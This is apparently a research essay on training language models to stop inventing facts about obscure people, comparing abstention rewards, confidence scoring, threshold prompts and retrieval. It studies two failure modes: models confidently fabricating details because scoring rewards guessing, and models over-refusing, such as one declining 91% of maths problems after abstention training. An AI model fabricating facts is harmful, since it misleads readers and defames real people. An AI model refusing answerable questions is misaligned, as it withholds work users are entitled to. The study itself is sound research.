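Scores based on Wikipedia don't help with people who have no Wikipedia page. Scores based on agreement between a model's repeated answers could in principle work for anyone, but like detection by repeated sampling, they don't distinguish a consistent guess from a stored fact. Training on them should therefore remove invented dates, which vary between answers, but keep invented nationalities, which tend to stay the same.

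*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) replaces the training answers a model is least confident in with "I'm not sure". That could leave typical guesses in place when the model is confident in them. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to write biographies with a requested level of accuracy, so a user could ask for a shorter, more accurate one.

### A score that makes guessing a bad bet

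Marking that gives no credit for "I don't know" makes any guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an average score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The table shows what a model that has stored nothing about a person can expect from its best guess.

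| Best guess | Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong marking | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| birthday | 0.3% | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| occupation | 40% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| nationality, from the name | 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

With the penalty, guessing birthdays and occupations lowers a model's expected score, but guessing a nationality from a name still raises it, even at t = 0.9. So a model that follows this rule perfectly could still say that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, was Italian.

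### Rewarding "I don't know" in practice

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the same rule with t fixed at 0.5. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose one answer is false and another is "I don't know". If both score −1, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The three-way reward gives "I don't know" a higher score, so training favours it over the false answer.

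The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B performed on CRAG, a set of factual questions, without retrieved documents. As before, the guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none beyond the original chat model | 40% | 45% | 15% | 74% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 43% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
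| fine-tuning with "I don't know" for questions it always missed | 26% | 40% | 35% | 53% |
| +1, 0 or −1 (TruthRL) | 39% | 16% | 45% | 27% |

The incentive argument lacked direct evidence, and the second and fourth rows come closest to providing it. The two models differed only in the reward, and the one that got no reward for declining to answer stopped declining altogether. But this comparison tests rewards in training, and doesn't show that how public benchmarks are scored has the same effect on commercial models.

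TruthRL also did well on a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, which are the ones most like questions about obscure people. With retrieved documents in the prompt, it declined to answer 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong. Some of the other methods got nearly all of them wrong.

Changing the reward for declining, *r*, changes how sure the model should be before answering. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering pays only if p is greater than (1 + r)/2. These results are for the same model with retrieved documents:

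| Reward for declining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 51% | 16% | 34% |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced correct answers by about six percentage points and wrong answers by less than four. A developer would choose the higher reward only if an error did considerably more harm than a missing answer.

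*KARL* (2026) reports that the same fixed rewards can also drive a model into an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and "I don't know", so declining keeps earning the higher reward. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are all equal and learning stops. To prevent excessive abstention in models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for declining according to the model's estimated chance of answering each question.

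Models also respond differently to the same reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for declining cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, and the model declined 41% of the questions. Granite-3.3-2B declined every question when given the same reward. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone didn't reduce fabrication, because the models so rarely said "I don't know" that there was little to reward. A request for a biography is also open-ended, so a model may need to see example biographies that include admissions of ignorance before reinforcement learning can help.

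### Stating confidence instead of declining

A model could also give its best guess and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their reward was

reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Consider "footballer" as a guess with a 40% chance of being right. If the model says it is certain, its average reward is −0.2. If it says it is 40% sure, the average is +0.16, the most it can get for that answer.

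On questions that required combining several paragraphs, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, well below the 0.46 after ordinary training but still large.

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is the probability that its answer is correct, so it always does best by giving the most probable answer. This training therefore doesn't discourage typical guesses. The model would still write "footballer" in the biography but add a warning, which helps only if it reaches the reader. A biography with a percentage after every claim would be unusual, and anyone who quoted it might leave the percentages out.

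### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues hoped that one model could adapt to any threshold in the prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Half of the questions came from PopQA, with equal numbers from each level of popularity.

With a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. This increase came from the permission to abstain rather than from the threshold. With the same instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models decline more often, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

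The models may have barely responded to the threshold because they couldn't estimate their own chance of being right. To test this, Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They still barely responded, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Larger models may do better. According to Moon, a 2026 version of the study by Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

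Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds. The model did not consistently apply thresholds it hadn't seen in training, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports finer control from a different training method, so the failure may not occur with every training method.

A separate program can apply the threshold instead by withholding any answer whose estimated probability is too low. This worked well at t = 0.5 when Moon calibrated the estimates on the test questions themselves. When Moon calibrated them on general trivia and applied them to PopQA, the program did worse at t = 0.75 than telling the model it could abstain. A developer who adjusts a system on questions about famous people can't assume that it will work on questions about obscure people.

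### More text about each person

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, so that may be a better stage for adding facts about people. Zucchet and colleagues' small models needed about 25 differently worded biographies of each person to learn nearly all the details. A developer could have another model rewrite each short notice in many ways. For ten million people with one 100-token notice each, 24 rewrites per notice would add 24 billion tokens, only about 0.4% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. A large model trained on mixed text might need more repetition.

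Rewriting a notice can't supply facts that the original left out. If an obituary doesn't mention a university, an accurate rewrite won't either, so a model trained on the rewrite still won't learn from it where the person studied. The model doing the rewriting might also invent a typical university, which would add a falsehood to the training text.

The order of the training data also affects how many facts a model learns. Zucchet and colleagues found that training first on a small group of people shortened the plateau before a model starts to learn individual facts. After the plateau, equal coverage worked best, because overall accuracy then depended on the people the model had read about least. Starting with a small group and then switching to everyone left the models with more stored facts than any fixed mix, especially when there were many people to learn about. The researchers call this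 result preliminary. Equal coverage is also impossible for people who appear in almost no text.

Many people will never be well documented, and some wouldn't want to be. ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen included his real home town and the number of his children. Better training data might have corrected the rest of the story, but he had no public role and might not have wanted a chatbot to give strangers an accurate account of his family. Declining to answer would have protected his reputation and his privacy.

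### Looking the person up

A model that looks a person up doesn't need to have stored the facts. Retrieval helps most when a reliable page exists but the model has learned little from it. A search can also show that no such page exists. *PhantomBench* notes that commercial chatbots often decline questions about invented concepts after a web search, probably because the search finds nothing.

A search that finds a little may be more dangerous than one that finds nothing. A court notice might give a man's name, age and town, and the model could then invent his occupation in the same confident tone. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever a search doesn't settle the question. The results from TruthRL show how retrieval affects both correct and wrong answers on CRAG:

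| Model | Without documents: right / wrong | With documents: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 40% / 45% | 49% / 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 39% / 16% | 57% / 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 31% / 48% | 49% / 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 25% / 9% | 50% / 17% |

Every model answered more questions correctly when given documents. But the models trained with TruthRL also gave more wrong answers with documents than without, because they declined fewer questions. The original Llama model gave only slightly fewer wrong answers with documents.

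Developers could include failed searches in training. Damani and colleagues did something similar when they removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of their examples and left only distracting ones in their place. For biographies, the distracting text could be a page about a namesake, or one that mentions the person without answering the question.

Some systems can't search because of privacy, security or cost. *PhantomBench* adds that searches in languages other than English may find too little even about real things, so a model that declines whenever a search fails would also decline to describe many real people.

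### Using the template in training

Because some fabrications follow a template, another possible change is to require more evidence for details that are easy to guess. Lu and colleagues suggest stricter checks for relations that a simple formula can fill, such as which country a landmark is in, but they didn't test this in training.

The scoring rule could use a different threshold, *t*, for each slot. Developers would estimate how often someone with no knowledge of the individual could guess the value, and set *t* above that figure. A birthday or an occupation could keep a threshold of 0.75. For a nationality that someone could guess from the name 95% of the time, *t* might be 0.96, and a wrong answer would lose 24 points. A guess based only on the name would then lose 0.25 points on average, while a model that had stored the fact and answered with 99% confidence would gain 0.75.

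The disadvantage is that the model would leave out many correct nationalities. It could instead write that the name is common in Italy, which is useful and isn't presented as a fact about the person.

Thresholds could also reflect the harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues note that their rule treats all errors alike, and that penalties based on real harm would be impractical because the harm depends on who uses the model and for what. It still seems possible to roughly separate more harmful errors from less harmful ones and set higher thresholds for the former. At t = 0.99, a model would lose 99 points for inventing a criminal conviction, so it would need strong evidence before including one.

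The second change is to fine-tune on examples in each genre that leave out some of the usual details. An obituary of a little-known doctor might give her name and profession and say that her education isn't known. Following Kang and colleagues, developers would have to choose people the model has stored little about and remove only the details it can't recall. They would also have to remove vague praise such as "after a distinguished career", since it too is an unsupported claim.

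Training on examples from one genre may not be enough, because models that learn to abstain in one setting often fail to do so in another. OLMo 3 stopped abstaining when a single line of the prompt changed, and a model that has learned to leave gaps in conference biographies might still invent the missing details in a reference letter. To test this, researchers could fine-tune one model on incomplete texts in a single genre and another on the same number of texts spread over several genres, then ask both to write in a genre that neither was fine-tuned on.

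### When a model declines too much

A model can achieve a low fabrication rate by refusing to answer, so a low rate alone isn't enough. In *PhantomBench*, many models abstained much more often on invented concepts than on common real ones, but the most cautious models also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. Some of those refusals were probably right, because a real term may have no place or date of origin to report.

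Teaching a model to abstain on one subject can make it decline questions it could answer on another. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know" to factual questions it always got wrong, then gave it school mathematics problems. It declined 91% of them and solved 2%, while the original model had solved 83%. A model trained with TruthRL solved 85% and declined 3%, so teaching abstention doesn't have to cause this damage.

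Refusing to answer also does much less harm when the subject is obscure. If each true detail in a biography earns 1 point and each false one loses 3, then at ChatGPT's FActScore error rates, a biography with 35 details would score about +7 for a very well-known person and −81 for one of the rarest. A refusal scores 0, so it would give up about 7 points on the first biography but avoid losing about 81 on the second. A developer could therefore accept quite a few unnecessary refusals about little-known people, as long as the model kept answering questions about well-documented ones.
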